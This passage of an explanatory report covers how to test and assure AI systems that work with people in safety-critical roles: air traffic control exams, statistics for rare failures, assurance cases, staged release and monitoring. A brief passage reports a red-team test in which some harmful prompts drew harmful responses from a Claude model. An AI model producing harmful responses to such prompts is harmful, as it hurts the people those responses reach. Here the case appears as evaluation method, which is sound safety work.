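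A research partnership called Project Bluebird has given AI agents the practical exams that trainee air traffic controllers take. NATS, which provides most of Britain's air traffic control, runs the project with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each agent controls simulated aircraft in three half-hour exercises that its developers have not seen. Instructors watch and write reports on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. An assessor then grades each skill, and a candidate must be satisfactory in all of them to pass.

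The researchers tested two agents, Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon, which searches for the most efficient safe routes.

| Agent and exam date | Skills graded satisfactory | Skills graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

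The safety failures are the most instructive because they show that expert judgement of how a candidate works can reveal a danger even when the harmful outcome is too rare to appear in a short test. Aircraft in these exercises must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and the assessors recorded no breach in their comments on either agent. Both would have passed a test that counted only breaches. But trainees must also give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, whatever the wind or the pilot's reaction time. The assessor noted six occasions when Hawk failed to ensure this, as well as one unsafe instruction.

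Expert judgement has its own errors. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 exercises, some performed by human trainees and others by agents. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The instructors graded agents about as consistently as trainees. Because their agreement was only moderate, a high-stakes decision should not depend on one instructor.

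Test conditions can also change the system being tested. NATS researcher Richard Cannon explains in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that his team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the live exam. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. The result was correct for the version tested, but a slower version that planned further ahead might have received a different grade.

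These exams tested agents working alone, so they provide only one of the three results that a joint test needs. Researchers could use the same exercises to measure how controllers perform alone and how they perform with an agent's advice. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the simulator used for the exams, on which researchers have developed five agents, including some that use machine learning. Hawk's six failures to ensure separation would make good planted errors for a joint test because a real system made them and, since no aircraft came too close, a controller would have to notice the danger in the instruction itself.

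## How many trials a claim of safety needs

Even a well-designed test can include too few cases. If the clinicians and the tool together find all 50 bleeds in a trial, they may still miss one bleed in 30 over the following year. The hospital needs to know the highest miss rate that is still plausible after 50 successes.

### The rule of three

Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

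(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 50 trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the exact bound as 5.8% after 50 clean trials and 13.9% after 20. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons when many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. It advises using the rule for samples of more than 30 patients.

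Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a clean run this long would happen at most 5% of the time if the true rate were above the bound. People often misread it as the probability that the true rate is below the bound. An assessor who wants a probability for the rate has to start from some belief about it before the test.

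| Claim | Clean trials needed | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4% of bleeds missed | 74 | About a month of the hospital's bleeds |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 bleeds missed | About 30,000 | 30 years of the hospital's bleeds |
| Less than one fatal crash in 10 billion miles | About 30 billion miles | Roughly 1,500 times what Waymo's self-driving cars had covered by 2020 |
| Less than one accidental nuclear launch in 10 million years | About 30 million system-years | More than 3 million years for nine nuclear-armed states |

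The last row is the ceiling that Saltini and Pan propose for nuclear command.

### Showing that the hospital meets its 4% limit

The hospital expects to miss some bleeds, so it can't count on a trial with no misses. If its true miss rate is 2.95%, the estimate for clinicians who review every scan in full, it has only an 11% chance of finding 74 bleeds in a row. One miss raises the number of bleeds it needs from 74 to 117, and a second raises it to 156.

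For larger numbers of misses, analysts often use the normal approximation:

upper bound ≈ r + 1.645 × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n),

where r is the observed miss rate and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal curve. Setting the upper bound equal to the limit L and solving for n gives

n ≈ 1.645² × r × (1 − r) ÷ (L − r)².

With an observed rate of 2.95% and a limit of 4%, the hospital needs data on about 700 bleeds, roughly eight months' worth. If clinicians hurry through 30% of bleeds, the estimated rate rises to 3.7% and the hospital needs about 10,700, which would take almost 11 years. The increase is so large because the gap between the rate and the limit shrinks from 1.05 percentage points to 0.3, and the number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of that gap.

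Improving a marginal system therefore often takes less effort than proving that it passes. If the hospital cuts the share of hurried readings from 30% to 10%, its expected miss rate falls to 3.2% and the trial needs only about 1,300 bleeds.

The approximation sets the upper bound too low when there are few failures. With no failures, it gives an upper bound of zero, which is absurd. Even at 700 bleeds, the bound is slightly too low. A miss rate of 2.95% means about 21 misses, but an exact calculation allows only 19. At that rate, the hospital needs about 1,000 bleeds by the exact method.

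The test also needs to allow for bad luck. If the system's true rate is 2.95%, its observed rate will be higher than that about half the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which applies the normal approximation to safety-related AI, therefore sets the length of a test to limit both the risk of accepting a system that is not good enough and the risk of rejecting one that is. For an 80% chance of passing, the hospital should plan for about 2,000 bleeds.

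The hospital must choose the length of the test in advance and report every attempt. A joint system whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, but that chance rises to 40% if the hospital can take the test up to ten times until it passes. Testers who want to stop early can use a sequential test, which accounts for repeated looks at the data. *Physical AI* describes one that needed up to 32% fewer trials to compare robot controllers.

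### Repeated runs and repeated readers

When an AI's answers vary, testers can get thousands of results cheaply by running it many times on each case. But if it gets a case right once, it will probably get it right again, so the later runs add little information. The usual correction is

effective trials = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same case. With 500 cases, 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.8, the 5,000 runs are worth

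5,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 610 independent trials.

Even with unlimited runs, the 500 cases would be equivalent to at most 500 ÷ 0.8 = 625 independent trials. If none of the 5,000 runs failed, a tester who treated them as independent would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.06%. Using the effective number of trials, 610, gives a bound of 0.5%, eight times higher.

A correlation of 0.8 is realistic. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven language models each judge ten times whether an answer was correct. On the main set of questions, the correlation between repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times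 each. On average, a model's five runs all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most.

Zhou and colleagues recommend running each problem two or three times to measure the correlation, then using the remaining runs on new problems. Their figures come from a setting that makes outputs less random than usual, so repeated runs could be more useful elsewhere.

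Testers also need to be clear about whether they are counting prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a test in which Anthropic gave its Claude 2 model 328 harmful prompts and sampled five responses to each. Anthropic reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The same paper calls the correction for correlated runs only a first approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each case its own failure rate.

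Correlation is a problem with people too, because some clinicians are better than others. Suppose ten clinicians each read 100 bleeds, and results from the same clinician have a correlation of only 0.05. The 1,000 readings are then worth

1,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 170 independent ones.

A hospital that wants to learn about its clinicians in general should test many of them on a moderate number of scans each, rather than a few volunteers on hundreds.

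### Separate evidence for each involvement mode

A large trial can still contain very little evidence about the most dangerous way of working. Suppose clinicians in a hospital trial miss none of 300 bleeds but hurry through 30 of the cases. The upper bound on the miss rate is 1% for the whole trial but about 10% for hurried readings. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use the rule of three in the same way to put an upper bound on the risk for a particular age group or sex.

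The 1% applies only while hurried readings stay at about a tenth of the total. If a bad winter pushes them up to half, the hospital has to combine the separate bounds:

0.5 × 1.1% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 5.6%.

This figure is more pessimistic than a true 95% bound, because the two modes are unlikely to be at their worst at the same time. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism grows whenever analysts combine several such bounds. The hospital can make the figure less pessimistic by testing more hurried readings, but no calculation can replace those tests.

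The miss rate must be no higher than 6% on every type of shift. On a shift where clinicians hurry through every scan, the expected rate is 5.45%. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is within the limit, the hospital would need about 4,600 hurried readings of scans that show a bleed. It gets about 300 a year, so this would take about 15 years. Planted scans and simulated night shifts could provide the cases sooner, and giving hurried clinicians more time would lower both the miss rate and the number of cases needed.

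### Failure rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot establish the lowest failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Suppose software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor began with no knowledge of its failure rate. They showed that

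P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After a test without failure, a system has a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only a 50% chance of another thousand, and a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours would take a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults is another ground for confidence, but it brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer to find. After 40 failures in one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio had risen to 70.

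A developer's good record also gives only limited assurance about its next system. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one-in-12 chance that the next system is not reliable enough.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure. Extrapolating from past improvement didn't help either. In one experiment, removing six bugs had cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs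 to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input but can be tested very quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. A head-scan tool running alone might come close to this testing speed, given enough scans with known answers. The joint system can't, because a clinician needs minutes for each scan. Testing 30,000 bleeds at their usual frequency would mean reading 300,000 scans, which would take clinicians 15,000 hours at three minutes each.

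Mathematical proof can replace some software testing. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. No such description covers how a tired clinician will respond when the system fails to flag a problem.

These arguments are decades old, but better AI does not weaken them because they depend on arithmetic, not on the technology of the time. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

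Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that no piece of software has to be that reliable. Under British nuclear guidance of the time, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed more protection, separate safeguards had to provide it.

### Rare-event simulation

Testers can study rarer failures by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then scaling the result down. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 alerts in a control room, a faulty sensor misleads the AI while the operator is busy with another alarm. Testers simulate that situation 1,000 times, and the operators and the AI fail together 20 times. The estimated contribution to the overall failure rate is

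1/10,000 × 20/1,000 = 2 in a million alerts.

In ordinary operation, the control room would handle 500,000 alerts, on average, for each such failure.

The estimate depends on knowing how often the dangerous condition occurs. If it actually occurs in one in 1,000 alerts, the failure rate is ten times the estimate. The estimate also leaves out every condition that the testers did not think of. Showing that all the other conditions together cause less than one failure in a million alerts would take 3 million trials without a failure, and simulation was meant to make such a large number of trials unnecessary.

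Engineers can often test a physical structure by loading it beyond what it will ever have to bear. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually cannot be tested this way, because it fails on specific and unobvious combinations of events. People have known sources of stress, including fatigue and workload, so simulation may predict the operator's failures better than the AI's. However, the operators must be real people, which again limits the number of runs.

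A safety claim can depend heavily on a simulator. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. If neither total had included a fatal crash, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be about one per 7 million miles from the road data and one per 3 billion miles from the simulation. The second bound is only as reliable as the evidence that simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. Rare-event simulation is most useful for finding weaknesses and comparing designs, and an assessor should treat any failure rate it produces as applying only to the listed conditions.

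### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing alone is not enough, assessors need a disciplined way to include other evidence, such as the system's design or the record of similar systems. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete distribution, and when a test shows no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on the shape of the prior they chose.

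Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only a partial prior, meaning the few beliefs the evidence supports. Infinitely many complete priors are consistent with it. The analyst finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test, and the assessor reports no more confidence than that.

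For example, suppose the hospital wants to claim that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 large bleeds. Before the test, the assessor is 80% sure that the rate is at most one in 10,000 and has no firm view about the other 20%. If the test then finds no misses, the worst case puts the whole 80% at exactly one in 10,000, the least favourable rate that the belief allows. It puts the remaining 20% just above one in 1,000, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as possible. After n clean cases, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

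0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ).

This method reaches 95% confidence after about 1,730 failure-free cases, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. If the assessor started only 50% sure, the method would require about 3,270 cases. It therefore saves testing only when the assessor has strong evidence beforehand.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how much an unjustified prior can affect the number of demands that safety software must handle before an assessor can be 99% sure it will handle the next 46 correctly. They compared a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, with a partial version that kept only the probabilities of three ranges: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000.

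| Failures observed | Demands needed, uniform prior | Demands needed, conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| One | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| Two | 13,855 | 75,760 |

With no failures, the conservative method needs about ten times as many demands as the method that uses a uniform prior. Much of this difference comes from the exact shape of the uniform prior, even though that prior looks neutral.

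With some partial priors, no amount of later success can support the claim after a single failure. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, once the fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that "it is better to be candid than conservative", because a deliberately pessimistic figure can mislead whoever uses it in a later decision. Suppose one tool misses none of 60 bleeds, and another misses 30 of 1,000. The upper bounds on their miss rates are about 5% and 3.9%. A hospital that compares only these bounds will choose the second tool, although the first may well be better and may just need a longer trial. Conservative bounds make sense for deciding whether a tool is safe enough to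 use, because an optimistic mistake can harm patients. When choosing between tools or deciding which to test further, the hospital should use its full range of beliefs about each tool's miss rate.

An assessor also can't reuse a worst-case prior for a different claim. Salako and Muhammad stress that the most pessimistic prior depends on the claim and the data, so a prior that is conservative for one claim may be optimistic for another.

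Justifying the 80% belief is the harder problem for joint systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, could justify such a belief for a self-driving car, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. A rule that clinicians fully read every unconscious patient's scan might serve a similar purpose in a hospital, but its reliability depends on people and so needs separate evidence.

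### Evidence from earlier versions

A software update creates a new joint system, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials starts again. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that evidence for a reliability claim must come from tests of the same software version. If the head-scan tool's supplier updates it every three months, the hospital sees only about 250 bleeds with each version and never reaches the 700 it needs.

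When the operating context changes only slightly, discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful, but keeping all of it is dangerous. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to give the old evidence partial credit. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. For each season, the assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90% sure that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter. The claim to be assessed is that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios.

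After 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor's confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter scenarios would add very little, because the remaining doubt is partly about whether winter evidence applies to summer.

In the example, the season changes but the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to later work, and updates are likely to be harder. The belief that summer is no worse than winter rests on a measurable difference, since dangerous conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. A supplier's assurance that a retrained model is better has no such basis until somebody tests the model. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can increase the failure rate by any amount. In the running example, the hospital might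 have been 90% sure that its update was harmless, yet the tool's miss rate rose from 5% to 8%.

Testing the tool on stored scans, like those that Lång and colleagues plan to keep from the Swedish mammography trial, would show its new miss rate within days. Clinicians would still have to read a sample of the bleeds it now misses, because their old record covers a different set of the tool's errors. Ten hospitals using the same version could together collect 2,500 bleeds in three months, though each would still need to test its own clinicians.

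## Assurance cases, staged release and monitoring in service

The head-scan hospital now has four results: the tool's miss rate on local scans, the clinicians' record without the tool, a test with planted errors and a log of hurried readings. It still has to decide whether clinicians may rely on the tool. An assurance case is the argument that leads from the results to that decision. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a stated claim is true.

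Their framework, written for the US Department of Defense, is meant to correct a weakness of separate reviews. In one example, security testers look for familiar software flaws and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both approve the robot, and neither notices that a doctored sensor input could make it move dangerously.

### A small case for the head-scan tool

The hospital's top claim is its requirement that the clinicians and the current version of the tool together miss at most 4% of bleeds. Suppose it starts cautiously and lets clinicians hurry through no more than 10% of the scans that show a bleed. Its case might look like this:

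| Part | Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | The tool misses at most 5% of bleeds | Its results on consecutive local scans | The "right answers" came from the original reports, so bleeds that everyone missed do not count |
| Clinician | Clinicians working alone miss at most 10% | Unaided sessions before the tool arrived | Their skill may decline with daily use of the tool |
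| Interaction | Clinicians let through at most 40% of the tool's misses under full review and 90% when hurried, and dismiss at most 1% of correct flags | A test with planted errors | They knew it was a test and looked harder |
| Operating conditions | Clinicians hurry through at most 10% of bleeds | Software logs of time per scan | An image can be open while nobody looks at it |

The joint-failure formula combines the AI, interaction and operating conditions:

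0.9 × 2.95% + 0.1 × 5.45% = 3.2%.

The clinicians' unaided record does not enter the formula. It supports a different need, which is coping when the tool breaks down.

The step from the sub-claims to the top claim needs its own defence. Every row could be true and the hospital could still miss more than 4%, for example if busy nights bring more faint bleeds than the test contained. Doubts also accumulate. If an assessor gives each of the four sub-claims a 95% probability, the probability that all four are true may be as low as

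1 − 4 × 5% = 80%.

A trial of the whole joint system avoids this problem because it supports the top claim directly. The sub-claims are still useful for identifying which evidence to replace when the hospital changes the software or the night rota.

### AMLAS, SACE and Assurance 2.0

The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy publishes two methods for building these cases. One of them, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), covers the machine-learning component. Developers start from the hazards of the wider system, derive safety requirements for the component, and then gather evidence on the training data, the trained model, its verification and its deployment. In the hospital, the hazard of an undetected bleed might lead developers to require a certain detection rate for faint bleeds, and therefore enough examples of them in the training data.

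SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) works alongside AMLAS and covers the whole autonomous system and its surroundings. For the head-scan tool, AMLAS would mostly produce the first row of the table, and SACE would extend the case to the operating conditions.

Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, applies to any kind of system and focuses on the quality of the argument. Its users build a case from a few standard kinds of step and must justify why the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them. They also record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim or step might be wrong. They must then refute each defeater, change the system, or openly accept the remaining doubt.

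The last column of the hospital's table is a list of defeaters. The hospital could answer the doubt about the planted-error test by hiding a few archived scans in ordinary shifts and checking that clinicians still catch as many of the tool's misses. The doubt about the logs is more serious. If half of the apparent full reviews are really glances, clinicians hurry through 55% of bleeds, and the miss rate becomes

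0.45 × 2.95% + 0.55 × 5.45% = 4.3%.

That breaks the limit, so the hospital cannot accept the doubt. It needs better evidence of attention, perhaps from eye tracking on a sample of shifts.

### The AI Clinician and 22 demonstrator projects

One published example, the AI Clinician, recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection in which organs begin to fail. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors treat sepsis with both but often disagree about the doses. The system was trained on hospital records by reinforcement learning, with a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if not.

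In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to one such system. They drew on expert clinicians and the existing literature to define four hazardous decisions, then used an American intensive-care database to count how often doctors had made them.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition arose | Doctors made the decision |
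|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, and the original AI recommended 20,079. The researchers then added a penalty for hazardous decisions to the AI's reward and retrained it. The new version recommended 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors made.

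The study is a good model of one part of the process because it follows a hazard through to a requirement, a redesign and a new measurement. It supports only a narrow safety claim, because the researchers penalised four kinds of decision and then counted the same four in the training data. This shows that the penalty worked, but reveals little about other hazards, such as giving extra fluid to a patient with heart failure. Some of the "hazardous" decisions may also have been sensible. Patients whose low blood pressure was left untreated tended to be less ill, and their doctors may have judged that treatment was unnecessary.

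No doctor saw the AI's advice, so the study provides no evidence about how doctors interact with the AI. Festor and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and leave field testing, a later part of AMLAS, for future work.

This gap is common. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 demonstrator projects supported by York's programme. One was the AI Clinician, and others involved cargo ships, mine-inspection drones and fruit-picking robots. Only one project used a method for studying the whole work system. That project's researchers adapted an AI platform, first piloted in Copenhagen, for the Welsh Ambulance Service. They observed and interviewed staff to learn how the people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings affected one another, and used the results to recommend how the service should use the AI.

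Other projects involved people in narrower ways, most often by consulting stakeholders. A project on self-driving cars called its framework "human-centred" because it predicted how drivers would take back control, but it did not study the wider system. The fruit-picking project scored its hazards by severity, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had considered the whole farm.

Such omissions could matter in intensive care, where Preston and colleagues suggest that automation could draw nurses away from the bedside. No test of the AI's accuracy would detect that change. They want a people-centred assurance framework to use alongside AMLAS and SACE. However, they judged the projects with hindsight and did not measure whether studying the work system had made any project safer.

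### Cases written to persuade

An organisation usually writes an assurance case because it wants to use the system. Critics such as Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argue that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft is one example. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the case had missed serious dangers.

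Leveson's remedy is to start by trying to show that the system is unsafe. Assurance 2.0 builds a similar search into the argument through defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. Both approaches would have helped with the AI Clinician, where an obvious defeater is that doctors might ignore its good advice and follow its bad advice.

Another remedy is independent checking. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners about how organisations come to trust AI in software engineering. A telecommunications architect told them that one AI system should generate a program and another should generate the safeguards that check it, since otherwise "you test what you implemented and not what you should". By the same reasoning, someone other than the person who chose the head-scan tool should choose the scans used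 to test it.

The York review found omissions that the project teams had left in place, which modestly supports having a second look. The review was not fully independent, because Ibrahim Habli also worked on the AI Clinician study. A regulator could test the remedies more rigorously by planting known flaws in several assurance cases and comparing how many of the flaws reviewers find with ordinary instructions, with a duty to list defeaters, and with no stake in the result. Until a remedy passes such a test, a long list of refuted defeaters should not by itself raise an assessor's confidence much, because a team can easily fill the list with doubts it already knows how to answer.

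### Reducing human review in stages

An assurance case need not support full reliance on an AI from the first day. Many practitioners Bosch and colleagues interviewed expect people to move from approving each of an AI's actions to supervising it. An underwater-vehicle engineer said people should always be in the loop at the start, and that organisations could "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows. Others described limits that confidence alone would not remove. A bank required a person in the loop for all its AI, and a defence engineer said the law, more than the technology, prevented looser human oversight.

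These expectations come from 18 people, so they are weak evidence that reducing oversight is safe. The same underwater engineer described a team that skipped a stage by extending a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a test area, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and set off its emergency shutdown.

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare proposes authorising AI models in stages, which it compares to learner drivers' L-plates. According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, new models would first be used under close supervision and tight restrictions, then gain fuller authorisation based on how they perform in practice. HTN reports that early users could be healthcare providers that have shown they are ready for AI.

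The head-scan hospital might use three stages:

| Stage | What clinicians do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Read every scan in full without seeing the tool's output | The tool meets its limits on local scans |
| Full review | Read every scan in full and see the flags | The joint system meets the 4% limit with 95% confidence |
| Reduced review | Glance at the scans that the tool scores as least likely to show a bleed | The joint system still meets the limit, and audits find few bleeds among those scans |

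In a year of silent running, the tool would miss about 50 bleeds at the hospital. If clinicians also missed 20 of them, the estimated overlap would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. But silent running cannot reveal over-reliance, because clinicians do not see the tool's advice.

Hiding the tool's output from clinicians also creates an ethical problem. If clinicians working alone miss 100 bleeds a year and the tool flags 80 of them, the hospital should not leave those 80 patients untreated to keep the experiment clean. Once the first clinician has filed a report, a second could promptly check every case where the report and the tool disagree.

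At the third stage, it matters a great deal which scans get less attention. If clinicians hurried through half of all scans at random, the miss rate would be

0.5 × 2.95% + 0.5 × 5.45% = 4.2%,

which is over the limit. Now suppose the half that the tool scores lowest contains only 10 of the year's 1,000 bleeds. The tool has missed all 10, and clinicians would let through four of them under full review and nine at a glance. Those five extra misses raise the rate from 2.95% to 3.45%, for the same saving in time. The Swedish mammography trial used a similar idea when it sent the second reading to the women with the highest risk scores.

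The hospital would still need about 3,000 bleeds, or three years of its own cases, to show with 95% confidence that a rate of 3.45% is within the limit. Ten hospitals with the same arrangement could collect that many in about four months. A glance may also miss a tumour that the tool was not designed to find, so the hospital should count other serious findings before it saves time this way.

Returning to an earlier stage of release should be much easier than advancing to the next one. A hospital may need a year of evidence before it reduces review, but one bad update is enough reason to restore that review the same day.

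### Indicators, and what they can hide

Kapusta and colleagues argue that any declaration of assurance must depend on continuing work to maintain it, with retesting at intervals or after particular events. The hospital therefore has to choose what to monitor.

| Indicator | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | A change in the tool or in how clinicians treat it | Which of the two has changed |
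| Time per scan | Growing pressure or fatigue | Whether the clinician is looking |
| Share of hurried reviews | How close the hospital is to its bound | Whether hurried scans are the difficult ones |
| Missed bleeds that come to light | Actual harm | Patients who never return |

The override rate is easy to collect and easy to misread. Compare a hurried department using the present tool with a careful one using a better tool that misses only 1% of bleeds. In 1,000 bleeds, they would do roughly this:

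| | Hurried, present tool | Full review, better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misses | 50 | 10 |
| Clinicians correct | 5 | 6 |
| Clinicians dismiss correct flags | 10 | 10 |
| **Total overrides** | **15** | **16** |
| **Bleeds missed in the end** | **55** | **14** |

The override rates are almost the same, but the hurried department misses four times as many bleeds, so a manager could not detect this difference by monitoring overrides alone.

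Some organisations judge a system mainly by its results in use. Bosch and colleagues observe that this works when feedback arrives quickly, but poorly when failures are silent. A bleed that both the tool and the clinician miss is a silent failure, because there is no disagreement to investigate. The hospital can have an expert recheck every flag a clinician dismissed, but it also needs random audits of scans that neither the tool nor the clinician flagged.

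Suppose there are 8,400 such scans a year, and 20 of them show a bleed under full review. An audit of 500 would find 1.2 bleeds on average. If clinicians began to hurry through everything, there would be 45 hidden bleeds, and the same audit would find 2.7 on average. The two counts could easily be the same by chance, so the audit is too small to detect the change reliably. An audit of 2,000 scans would find an average of 4.8 bleeds in the first case and 10.7 in the second, which is usually enough of a difference to notice. At three minutes a scan, the larger audit would take experts 100 hours a year.

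The hospital can learn more from those hours by auditing a larger share of the hurried scans and of those that scored just below the tool's threshold, then weighting the results to represent the whole year. It should still audit some of the lowest-scoring scans. Otherwise it will never find the bleeds to which the tool gave very low scores, and clinicians spend the least time on these scans under reduced review.

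Some changes should trigger a reassessment before any indicator moves:

- The supplier changes the software or its threshold.
- The hospital installs a new scanner or starts to receive different patients.
- Managers change the screen layout, the staffing or the time allowed per scan.
- A clinician and the tool together miss a large bleed.

HTN reports that the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wants both monitoring in use and a process for manufacturers to report worsening performance. For planned updates, a regulator can approve a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out in advance what developers may change and how they will check the result. The commission's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting* (2026) record an agreement to consider how monitoring fits into these plans. A plan for the head-scan tool should also include a short test with clinicians, because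 an update can change which bleeds clinicians have to catch.

An automotive architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues plans to collect safety evidence over the next four or five software releases. This approach suits a tool whose supplier updates it every three months, provided the early releases operate under tighter review while the evidence builds up.

### Keeping people able to do the work

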